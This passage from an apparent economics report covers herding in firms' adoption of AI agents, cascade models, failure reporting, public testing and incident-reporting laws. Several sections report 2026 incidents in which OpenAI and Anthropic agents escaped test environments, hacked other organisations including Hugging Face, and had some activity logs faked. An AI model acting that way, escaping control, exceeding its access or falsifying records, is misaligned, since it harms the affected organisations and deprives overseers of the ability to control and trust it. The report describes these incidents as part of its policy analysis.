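Observational studies can show what firms do, but they again make it hard to tell influence from similarity. Firms that use AI tend to have ties to other firms that use it, often in fairly closed clusters. Researchers call it an epidemic effect when contact with existing users makes a firm more likely to adopt. A software supplier might start using AI after seeing how a customer uses it. But the two may also have chosen to work together because both were technically advanced, or they may recruit from the same university. It is similarly hard to tell whether firms are influencing each other when many in an industry begin to advertise for AI skills in the same month.

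*Who Adopts AI?* (2026), which links surveys of Danish firms and individuals to administrative records, concludes that AI adoption depends primarily on firms' capacities. Firms in the same cluster may share these capacities. Closed clusters also make general herding less likely, because firms outside them may see little of what happens inside.

A firm's current use of AI is a much better guide to its plans than news about its peers. According to Ferrando and colleagues, firms that didn't use AI planned to devote 4% of their investment to it, compared with 11% for moderate users and 20% for significant users. The 16-point gap between the first and last groups is about nine times the effect of the news in the European experiment. Heavy users may have been following their own evidence that AI works well for them. They may also have been enthusiastic about AI, or well suited to it, from the start.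 The comparison probably understates how much peers matter, because hearing two figures in a telephone interview is a much weaker influence than watching competitors for years.

### What executives say about their motives

In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The statement isn't limited to AI, and an executive could agree with it because of one hasty purchase, so it is hard to tell how much AI investment is made this way. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it has an interest in publicizing the idea that companies are in a race.

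Fear of falling behind isn't a sign of an informational cascade either, since an executive can feel it while doubting the technology. The answer also doesn't show whether the company had tested anything, or what it would have done if its rivals had held back.

Other surveys give a more sober impression. When Baumann and colleagues asked firms that used AI for their two main reasons, the most common answers were improving core processes (28%) and improving other processes (25%), followed by supporting research and innovation, lowering staff costs and widening the range of products. Among firms that used AI little or not at all, the most common obstacles were a lack of skills and doubts that AI would be useful to them. None of the five reasons for using AI mentions competitors, but firms had to choose from a fixed list, and few people like to say that they are following others.

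Both sets of answers can be true of the same company. A retailer may use AI to process orders faster, but have started this year instead of next because a rival did. It would give the first motive if asked why it uses AI, and the second if asked about the risk of falling behind. Stated reasons can also be wrong, as the American working paper on early adopters suggested.

### What is missing for agents

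None of these experiments concerned AI agents in particular. In the European one, a larger French retailer would have learned that 30% of similar firms had invested in AI, but those firms might have bought chatbots, demand-forecasting software, or a system that reads invoices. The retailer could infer almost nothing from the figure about whether to let an agent pay refunds without approval. Nor could researchers infer from the retailer's answer about its AI budget what permissions it meant to give an agent.

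The surveys that do cover agents, such as the British government's and the one by PYMNTS, count users but don't test how firms respond to each other. Their results also vary widely. In IBM's survey, 61% of chief executives said they were adopting agents and preparing to use them at scale. Later the same year, only 24% of the large American companies that PYMNTS surveyed were piloting agents or using them in production. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they told firms how many of their peers had deployed agents and then tracked what the firms did.

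The results for AI in general could be a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. Firms might respond less to news about agents because they would suspect, as the Italian firms may have with AI, that many rivals are only experimenting. Or they might respond more, because serious failures may be so rare that a firm's own pilot is unlikely to reveal one, which would make other firms' experience more valuable.

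A larger gap is that the researchers in these experiments did not record firms' private evidence of how reliable agents are. Suppose two shops each raise their AI budget by 2 percentage points after hearing about their competitors. One has never tested an agent, so it has sensibly given some weight to the only evidence it has. The other has just seen an agent get 10 out of 100 refunds wrong, but raises its budget anyway. The two shops would look the same in the data, although only the second has set aside its own evidence. A central bank could begin to tell them apart by asking firms, before telling them about their competitors, whether they have tested an agent on the work in question and how often it failed.

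## How easily a settled pattern reverses

A firm that has ignored its own bad pilot to follow its peers may change its mind when new evidence becomes public. In the basic theory, a little evidence is enough, which is what economists mean when they call a cascade fragile. Real firms may be slower to reverse course, because some misjudge how much evidence their peers' choices contain and others have already spent money they can't recover.

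### What one failure report can do

With p = 0.7, two adoptions put the public odds at 5.4 to 1 in an agent's favour, and a thousand more adoptions don't change them. A published failure report that is as informative as one bad pilot would lower the odds to 2.3 to 1. If the next firm's own pilot also goes badly, its evidence is balanced and it rejects the agent, so its decision depends on its pilot again.

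The herd may not reverse. If the agent is unreliable, the next firm still has a 30% chance of a good pilot, in which case it would adopt the agent and restart the cascade at once. Across all possible sequences, firms end up rejecting the unreliable agent 59% of the time and return to adopting it 41% of the time. If the agent is reliable and the report was bad luck, they return to adopting it 95% of the time.

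Even weaker news can be enough if firms toss a coin when their evidence is balanced, as in the 1992 version of the model. The odds then reach only about 3 to 1, and a report that is right 57% of the time makes the next firm heed its own pilot. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe models in which the best choice can change, as it may when a vendor updates an agent. In these models, behaviour can shift much more often than the best choice does.

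All this depends on firms knowing that most adopters copied. A firm that counts ten adoptions as ten good pilots will think the odds are 4,800 to 1. The table shows how failure reports, each as informative as one bad pilot, would change the two sets of odds.

| Failure reports | Correct odds | Odds for a firm that counts ten adoptions as independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 to 1 in favour | 4,800 to 1 in favour |
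| One | 2.3 to 1 in favour | 2,050 to 1 in favour |
| Two | Even | 880 to 1 in favour |
| Four | 5.4 to 1 against | 160 to 1 in favour |
| Nine | 380 to 1 against | 2.3 to 1 in favour |

The mistaken firm starts to heed its own pilot only after nine reports, by which time the agent is almost certainly unreliable. With twenty adopters, it would need nineteen reports. Unlike the theoretical cascade, which is equally fragile at any size, a herd of such firms becomes harder to break as it grows, as runs did in the laboratory.

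Many failure reports are also less informative than a pilot, because they don't give the number of tasks that the agent got right.

### Why firms keep what they have deployed

Each firm in the basic model decides once. In practice, bad news can stop new firms from adopting an agent without persuading existing users to abandon it.

Suppose again that a shop gains £100,000 from a reliable agent and loses £100,000 from an unreliable one, so a newcomer should adopt the agent only if it is at least 50% confident that the agent is reliable. A shop that has already deployed the agent, and would have to spend £60,000 to restore its old process, should keep the agent unless that confidence falls below 20%. If the odds that the agent is reliable start at 5.4 to 1, two failure reports are enough to remove a newcomer's reason to adopt, but it takes four to make an existing user leave. After two or three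 reports, adoption could therefore stop completely while every current user kept the agent.

Existing users don't have to rely on published reports, because they see the agent's work every day. But if going back would cost more than £100,000, the shop in this example should keep even an agent it knows to be unreliable. It might reasonably wait for the vendor's next model, given how much some recent ones have improved.

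Going back to working without agents may be hard largely because experienced staff have left. A new employee has to learn which suppliers send faulty kettles and which customers make dishonest claims, and there may be nobody left to teach them. Contracts can delay a return, since a shop that has paid for a year of an agent saves little by stopping early. A firm may also go back when its contract ends. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026), the research company Gartner expects that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will give up agents built by vendors' engineers, because costs will rise and the firms won't be able to develop the systems further on their own.

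Managers have a more personal reason to delay. A manager who removes an agent while rivals keep theirs makes a little-known mistake public and is alone in being wrong. It is safer for the manager to narrow the agent's work without announcing it, much as the stock analysts quietly dropped companies that had disappointed them.

Investors may add to this pressure. Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AI skill herding and capital investment*, compared firms' job advertisements and employees' profiles with the investment the firms attracted. Firms whose advertisements for AI skills resembled their peers' attracted more capital if they also had strong technical staff and were close to centres of AI expertise. For such a firm raising $1 million a year, the gain was roughly $630,000. For a firm in a similar location without the technical staff, imitation was associated with about $510,000 less.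 Firms whose employees' actual AI skills resembled those at peer firms saw no such benefit.

A firm of the first kind might therefore lose investors by visibly retreating from AI, while one of the second kind might please them. This inference applies evidence about hiring to agents, and firms may advertise more jobs because they expect new investment. Executives seem to worry about both mistakes. In a survey by Gartner (2026), miscalculating AI strategy and losing ground to competitors with AI both entered the top five emerging risks in the third quarter.

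### Klarna's return to human staff

The best-known reversal is by Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 it said its customer service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

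Klarna's return to hiring people was smaller than it sounded. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time and that Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left. The company had also never done without human staff. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" that Klarna still used through outside contractors and hoped eventually to replace with the new freelancers. Within two weeks, Siemiatkowski said the company wasn't backing away from AI, according to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

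Customer Experience Dive reports that by that autumn, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had still risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, though its number of customers had grown by about a third. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to saving money and lost experienced staff. Leggett thought the assistant suited the many simple questions and that people should handle the rest.

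Klarna changed how it divided work between AI and people, and kept expanding the AI's share. Its assistant is also a doubtful example of an agent. A technology writer who tried it in 2024 found that it recited documents and quickly passed customers to a person, which is closer to what a chatbot does. Yet Masi and colleagues describe a company that had to "reverse course and rehire". A manager who knows only this account would take Klarna's experience as much stronger evidence against AI than it was.

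McDonald's is a clearer case of abandonment. Ivanova reports that it tested AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years and ended the effort after errors that included an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. The trial lasted that long despite such obvious errors, which suggests that even an easily reversed project can continue for years. Salesforce cut its agents from hundreds to a few, but the executive who described the cut to Lazzaro said that every department was using agents, so it was not a retreat from them.

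### What counts as a cancelled project

In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It described most projects at the time as early experiments "driven by hype". It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents really did, and that the others had renamed chatbots and older automation. The announcement cites a poll of 3,412 people at an online seminar, but the poll measured how much their organisations had invested, not cancellations.

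The deadline is still a year away, and no published count follows a fixed set of agent projects to completion. Results from several surveys on similar questions vary widely. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. *AI Rollback* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations in a survey by the software company CambrianEdge.ai have abandoned or scaled back AI initiatives. Both figures cover AI in general.

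*New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* (Carey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision makers for Sinch, a company that sells communications software. It found that 74% of their firms had rolled back or shut down a live AI agent that dealt with customers. According to TechRadar, this means at least one agent, and 62% of firms had such agents in use. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 36% of firms had withdrawn an agent and were still running others, and at least 12% had withdrawn one and had none left.

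A share of firms also can't be compared directly with Gartner's share of projects. If every firm had launched ten agents, and each agent had an independent 13% chance of being withdrawn, about three-quarters of firms would have withdrawn at least one. With three agents per firm, the chance would have to be about 36% to produce the same result. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* reports a higher rate of withdrawal among firms with fully mature safeguards, possibly because they notice failures that others miss, or because they run more agents or riskier ones.

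Meanwhile, large firms have been using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%, which might mean that smaller firms had stopped adopting agents or that as many were giving them up as starting. Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers found that a lower share of organisations, 17%, had deployed agents, according to Huxiu's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026).

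Growth is consistent with Gartner's forecast. If firms cancelled 40 of 100 projects and started 90 others, the total would rise to 150. Gartner also expected a third of business software to include agents by 2028. A 40% cancellation rate wouldn't show that firms had been following each other. If half of all agents are unreliable, a firm that tests carefully should cancel about half of its pilots. It would be better evidence of a herd reversing if many firms withdrew agents from unsupervised work soon after others did, but Gartner's forecast doesn't separate such withdrawals from cancelled pilots.

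### Adoption after the 2026 disclosures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and both companies paused some training, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). By late September, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

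McKinsey's survey can't show how firms reacted, because it ended on 8 June (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). More recent evidence comes from Ramp, which provides US businesses with corporate cards and can see what they buy. In September, 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI (Benaich, 2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the rise since late 2022 as steady. AI spending by the businesses in Ramp's data reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September's level (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). The Census Bureau's broader measure of AI use was also higher in early October than in the spring.

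These figures show no sign of a general retreat, but adoption might have grown faster without the disclosures. Most of the spending also has little to do with autonomous agents. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' use of AI models drops sharply outside the working week and that weekend use isn't growing. Agents working around the clock should produce a flatter pattern. Firms may still have agents, since one that starts work only when an employee sends it an invoice would also follow office hours. But the finding does mean that many firms could withdraw their agents with little effect on total spending.

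A firm that took the disclosures seriously might also keep its agent but reduce the agent's permissions. A shop could lower the refund cap from £500 to £50, or block the agent's access to the wider internet, without changing what it pays for the agent. Some firms had good reason to do nothing. The incidents showed that capable models could take harmful actions to complete a task, which matters for any agent with broad access to computer systems, but they were much weaker evidence about how often a refund agent misreads a delivery date.

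So continued growth fits several explanations. Firms may have judged, on their own evidence, that their agents were safe enough, or they may have been too impressed by the number of other users to reconsider. Even if a true cascade broke, the totals might barely change. If the agent was reliable and the next firms went back to relying on their own pilots, 70% of them would still adopt it. To detect a change, researchers would need to know whether firms had begun to test more and whether those with bad results had stopped adopting.

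The share prices of AI companies are a poor substitute for this information. A price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If they expected its sales to double and sales rise by only half, its shares may fall even though more firms are using its products. Kharazian's figures for October partly fit this pattern, with record spending alongside signs that earlier assumptions of rapid growth were too optimistic. A long fall in share prices could eventually reduce use, for instance by forcing vendors to charge more, but that effect would need to be measured separately.

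### Failing and retreating together

Firms can also retreat at the same time because their agents share a fault. Many agents from different vendors run on the same few models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that in May 2026, among US companies that pay for AI through Ramp, Anthropic had 41% of the market and OpenAI had 39%.

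Suppose forty shops have refund agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, five or more shops will have one in the same month only about once in 20,000 months. If all forty agents use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update to it, the average number of failures is the same, but all forty agents fail in the same month, about once every eight years.

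Such a failure would be much harder to overlook than the scattered refusals of valid claims described earlier. Forty shops in trouble in one week would attract journalists, so news of the fault might reach firms that would never have heard about a single shop's problem. The shops would also find it harder to recover, because they would need two hundred temporary workers at once, rather than the five that one shop could request from a staffing agency, and few of the people who used to do the work may still be available.

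Companies can change models instead of giving up agents. Begeek describes business customers as quick to move between providers as performance and prices change. Switching is easier for an employee who uses a chatbot than for a shop that must retest its refund agent on the new model. If most of the shops moved to the same competitor, they would soon depend on a single model again.

Other firms may misread a shared failure just as they misread a crowd of adopters. Suppose the public odds favour an agent by 5.4 to 1, and five shops then report trouble from one faulty update. If the update is as informative as one bad pilot, the odds should fall to 2.3 to 1. A firm that counts the five reports separately will think the odds are nearly 13 to 1 against the agent, and will reject it even if its own pilot goes well. Forecasts can also be counted more than once. Huxiu was still repeating Gartner's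 40% figure in October 2026. A manager who had read it in several articles over sixteen months would have seen only one forecast, made before many of the current models existed.

A retreat from AI agents can also be a mistaken cascade. Suppose that in the same month, three shops remove the agents that handle their refunds. The first found a cheaper contractor, the second lost the only employee who understood the software, and the third followed the other two. Outsiders might take the removals as three bad reports from experienced users and avoid using agents, although none of the shops had found its agent unreliable.

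Wrongly rejecting an agent is in one respect a more lasting mistake than wrongly adopting one, because firms that adopt a bad agent keep producing evidence against it, even if they don't publish it, while firms that reject a good one produce no further evidence about it. In theory a cascade of rejection is just as fragile as one of adoption, and one good public result as informative as a single pilot could lead firms to reconsider, but some firm has to be running the agent to obtain that result.

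## Making test results and failures public

Public information can break a mistaken cascade or stop one from forming, but how much firms learn from it depends on what it covers. Governments, industry groups or vendors could publish which firms have adopted an agent, how it performed in independent tests, or how often it has failed in use.

| Information | What it shows about reliability | What it leaves out |
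|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Little, once firms have begun to copy each other | Pilot results, permissions and withdrawals |
| Independent tests | How often the agent fails on the tested tasks | Differences between those tasks and a firm's own work, and the effects of later updates |
| Failures in use | How the agent fails in real work, and how often if the number of tasks is known | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

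Suppose again that a good refund agent fails once in 1,000 refunds and a bad one once in 100, and that each shop runs a pilot of 100 refunds. If shops see each other's decisions but not each other's pilot results, they end up making the wrong choice about one time in eight. If ten shops published their failure counts, anyone could combine the results from all 1,000 refunds and make the right choice about 99% of the time.

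A count of an agent's failures in use is informative only alongside the number of tasks it handled. Eight failures suggest a good agent if it processed 8,000 refunds, but a bad one if it processed 800.

### Publicizing adoption rates

Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments tell firms how productive new technologies are and how many of their competitors use them, because the Italian firms far underestimated their competitors' use and may have invested too little as a result. Such campaigns would also be cheap compared with the subsidies Italy already offers for advanced technology.

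They also expect the effects to spread from firm to firm. In their experiment, each extra percentage point of adoption that a firm expected among its competitors raised its own chance of planning to use robots by about 0.7 points. If all firms responded this strongly to each other's actual adoption, a policy that directly raised adoption by one point would eventually raise it by 1/(1−0.7), or about 3.3 points. This is a rough illustration, because the firms were forecasting their competitors' use of either AI or robots, and the experiment found no clear effect on plans for AI.

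Such spillovers would spread a bad agent as readily as a good one. Once a cascade has begun, the further adoptions a government announces add no evidence, but firms that mistake them for independent choices will become more confident. A campaign is easier to justify when firms have good evidence about a technology and hold back only because they think nobody else wants it. An accurate adoption figure could also calm some firms, such as the British adopters who wrongly believed that most businesses already used AI.

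A campaign would give better evidence of reliability if it also reported how many adopters had kept their agents. Suppose 90% of firms keep a good agent for a year, and 60% keep a bad one because going back would be expensive. If 18 of 20 adopters still have the agent after a year, and each decided independently, the odds favour a good agent by about 92 to 1. Statistical offices that survey the same firms repeatedly could collect this information by adding one question.

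### How accurate a public test must be

A weak public test can do harm by leading firms to ignore their own pilots, as the leaderboard example showed. The rarer failures are, the larger a test has to be. The table shows the results for tests of the refund agent, assuming the tester passes an agent whenever its failure count is more likely for a good agent than for a bad one.

| Refunds in the test | Most failures allowed | Good agents that pass | Bad agents that pass | Chance that the verdict is right |
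|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 37% | 77% |
| 300 | 1 | 96% | 20% | 88% |
| 500 | 1 | 91% | 4% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 98% | 1% | 99% |

Shops that run their own pilots and watch each other's decisions are eventually right about 87% of the time. If they relied only on the verdict of a public test of 300 refunds, they would be barely more accurate, but with a test of 1,000 they would be a good deal more accurate.

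Publishing the number of failures is more useful than publishing only that an agent passed. In the test of 300 refunds, a good agent is 15 times as likely as a bad one to have no failures, but only 1.5 times as likely to have exactly one. Both results are passes, but a shop that knew an agent had passed narrowly would give more weight to its own pilot.

A larger test can't make up for unsuitable tasks. If the result of the 1,000-refund test also holds for a particular shop's claims 85% of the time, the test is right for that shop only about 84% of the time. If an agent passes the test but then fails once in the shop's own pilot of 100 tasks, the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in the agent's favour, but two failures should be enough for the shop to reject it.

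### Independent testers and certificates

Even a well-designed test can mislead if vendors choose which results to publish. A vendor that submits three equally bad versions of an agent to the 100-refund test has about a 75% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise. A tester can prevent this by publishing every attempt. Keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly can also make it harder for vendors to tune their agents to the test.

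It also matters who pays the tester. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An industry group could pay for tests of AI agents in the same way, though a wrong refund is harder to define than a wrong pollution reading.

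Testers also need access. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, the investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity earlier, and the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. The public learned a good deal from their report about how the agents behaved, but little about how well the company had controlled them.

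No law described here requires a refund agent to have a certificate. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits of the leading AI companies. The EU's AI Act will require assessments of high-risk systems, though providers can assess many of these themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover. This gives agents a place in the certification system but doesn't set a maximum failure rate for them.

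### Who must report failures

Several recent laws require companies to report serious AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has also published a non-binding common framework for describing incidents.

| Rules | Who must report | What counts | Who receives reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Applies formally, but the rules on which systems are high-risk don't yet |
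| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some deception of the developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | Much the same as in California | A new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody | A broad range of harms, including harm to property | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Voluntary |

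The EU requires providers to report serious AI incidents, but this duty will have very little practical effect until the main rules on high-risk systems start to apply. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the July amendments postponed the main high-risk rules. These now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

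The official guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, and the European Commission published a draft that September, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July amendments. A separate duty to report serious incidents already applies to companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, but not to a shop that uses one.

California requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York will allow 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

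The OECD's framework could make reports easier to combine by having databases collect the same information, but a common form doesn't give anyone a reason to report. The Commission's draft guidance is intended to align with the framework.

Other firms will see little of what companies report. The EU's Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission, but not the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) finds the same exemption in New York. From January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a shop is unlikely to learn from it which model to avoid. The state's form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal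 use of the model. It doesn't cover how many tasks the model had completed, so even a full set of reports wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate.

### Whether an ordinary failure counts

Suppose a refund agent rejects one valid claim in fifty, or refunds £4,000 for a £40 kettle. Neither failure would normally fall under these laws. The EU doesn't list refunds as a high-risk use, and the loss is too small to count as serious harm to property. The California and New York laws wouldn't apply because the shop doesn't develop large models and nobody has been hurt. If the agent leaked customers' personal details, European data-protection law might require the shop to tell a regulator, but the regulator would record the leak as a data breach, and other firms might never connect it with that agent.

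The EU's reporting rules are more likely to cover an agent that interviews job applicants, because the EU classes recruitment as a high-risk use. If the agent systematically rejected people because of their ethnicity, its provider would eventually have to report this as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The firm using the agent would also have to inform the provider and the authorities, but that duty starts only in December 2027. An agent that was merely bad at choosing good employees would still go unreported.

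California's law can miss much more alarming failures. According to Mission Local, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some activity logs were faked, but a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers models that deceive their developer only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public found out about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it.

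The incident has led to calls for broader rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new ones, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. These proposals concern dangerous behaviour by the most advanced models, so they may help firms avoid an agent that hacks other companies but probably not one that misreads delivery dates.

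This narrow scope is deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy on serious risks. A regulator that received a report of every mistaken refund might also overlook the most important reports. Firms choosing an agent need a different system that collects and shares reports of many small failures.

### How aviation shares its mistakes

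Aviation has had such a system for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The US aviation regulator started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a pilot's licence. It removes identifying details from the reports, warns the industry about urgent hazards, and publishes many of the reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover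 crimes or accidents.

The scheme has attracted well over a million reports, so people will report mistakes under the right conditions. Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and guaranteed them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the protection and how much to the obligation.

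It is hard to tell how many accidents pilots' voluntary reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots may report one kind of mistake far more readily than another.

An aviation report is useful to other crews because it can still identify the type of aircraft and the airport. A similar scheme for AI agents could remove a shop's name but keep the model version, the kind of task, the agent's permissions and roughly how many tasks it had done. California's yearly summary may anonymise too much to be useful in this way.

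Some conditions that helped reporting work in aviation are missing for agents. Pilots usually know when they have nearly had an accident, and many fly the same aircraft to the same airports. A shop, however, may never discover that its agent refused a valid claim, and its agent's instructions and tools may differ from every other shop's. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because doing so may protect their licence. A shop that isn't at risk of a penalty would need another incentive, such as access to other shops' reports in exchange for its own.

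### Costs and risks of publishing

Companies may fear that a published report of a failure will become evidence in a lawsuit. A law could stop claimants from using the report itself while leaving them free to prove the failure in other ways. A customer who never received a refund could still sue with a bank statement and the shop's emails. Giving companies immunity for the failure would probably produce more reports, but customers would lose the ability to recover their losses from the company.

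Cost is a stronger objection to compulsory reporting than to shared testing. A small shop might need a day to investigate and describe one bad refund, while a large company can employ staff to do it. Similar concerns apply to developers. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI's request for a stronger law could also help it keep its lead by burdening competitors. Regulators could exempt small firms, or collect failure reports only from a sample of paid volunteers.

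A test is easier to justify when several shops share it. Suppose the 1,000-refund test costs £150,000, ten times as much as a pilot of 100 tasks. Suppose also that a shop gains £100,000 from a good agent and loses £100,000 from a bad one. A shop that follows the test instead of other shops' decisions gains about £11,000 more on average, so the test is worthwhile if at least 14 shops use it. If the vendor changes the model every few months, though, somebody will have to pay for the test again.

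Vendors may also object that publication reveals trade secrets. A failure rate doesn't show how an agent works, but competitors could use the number of refunds behind it to estimate how much a shop sells. Publishing a range, such as 1,000 to 5,000 refunds, would hide most of this and keep the rate useful. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

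Publishing a security flaw before the vendor has fixed it can help attackers, so security researchers commonly tell the vendor first and publish the details later. Shops could still be told immediately that an agent has a serious flaw and that they should reduce its permissions, without being told how to exploit it. Attackers can learn where to look from even a vague warning, so when a fix is close, it may be necessary to wait longer before publishing anything. This concern doesn't justify hiding how often an agent makes ordinary errors, such as misreading a delivery date.

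Reporting rules can also become a formality. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may submit documents that satisfy SB 53 without improving anyone's understanding, unless the state analyses and shares what it learns. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. A firm that must publish every ordinary failure it finds also has a reason to stop looking for them. A regulator could reduce that temptation by having an independent tester check a random sample of each agent's completed tasks, including those the firm recorded as successes.

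## Keeping firms' decisions independent

Publishing test results gives firms new evidence about an agent. Other measures are meant to ensure that each firm's decision still reflects the evidence from its own pilot.

### Letting some firms decide unseen

Suppose eleven shops each run a pilot that is right 70% of the time, and decide without knowing what the others chose. An industry group then publishes all eleven decisions. The majority is right about 92% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a cascade. If the shops split 6 to 5, the next shop's own pilot still affects its decision, so learning continues for a while. Across all possible splits, later shops eventually settle on the right choice about 95% of the time.

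Economists call firms that decide alone in this way "guinea pigs". In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2000) studied forcing some people to decide early as a strategy for both a planner and a company whose product may be worthless. Sgroi says promotions can serve the same purpose because they help a seller overcome herding.

The guinea pigs earn less by deciding without watching the other shops. Suppose a reliable agent gains a shop £100,000 and an unreliable one loses it £100,000. Each guinea pig is right only 70% of the time and earns about £10,000 less, on average, than if it had watched the others. The first two in line lose nothing, since they would have relied on their own pilots anyway, but the eleventh loses about £14,000. Later shops gain roughly £10,000 each, so their gains cover the guinea pigs' losses once about a dozen of them have decided. In a group of 100 shops,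 the share of right decisions rises from 84% to 92%.

When pilots are less reliable, more firms need to decide without seeing what others chose. In *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016) simulated 100 people whose signals were right 60% of the time. The best number to have decide independently at the start was 30, which made about 79% of all decisions right, compared with about 69% when everyone could see all earlier decisions. Successive groups of 21, each seeing the earlier groups' decisions but not those of its own members, reached 81%.

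These designs require someone to know who will decide first. Bahar and colleagues also tested a design without this requirement, in which a few prominent people see everyone's choices and everyone else sees only the prominent people's choices. With 1,000 people, 20 of them prominent, and signals that were right 70% of the time, 97% of decisions were right. The design works because many ordinary people have usually decided alone before the first prominent person acts. It would fail if famous companies adopted first, as vendors of AI agents would like. In the simulation by Almirall and colleagues, adoption also spread far more readily from well-connected early adopters than from random ones, so a famous company's mistake would do more harm.

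### Who pays the guinea pigs

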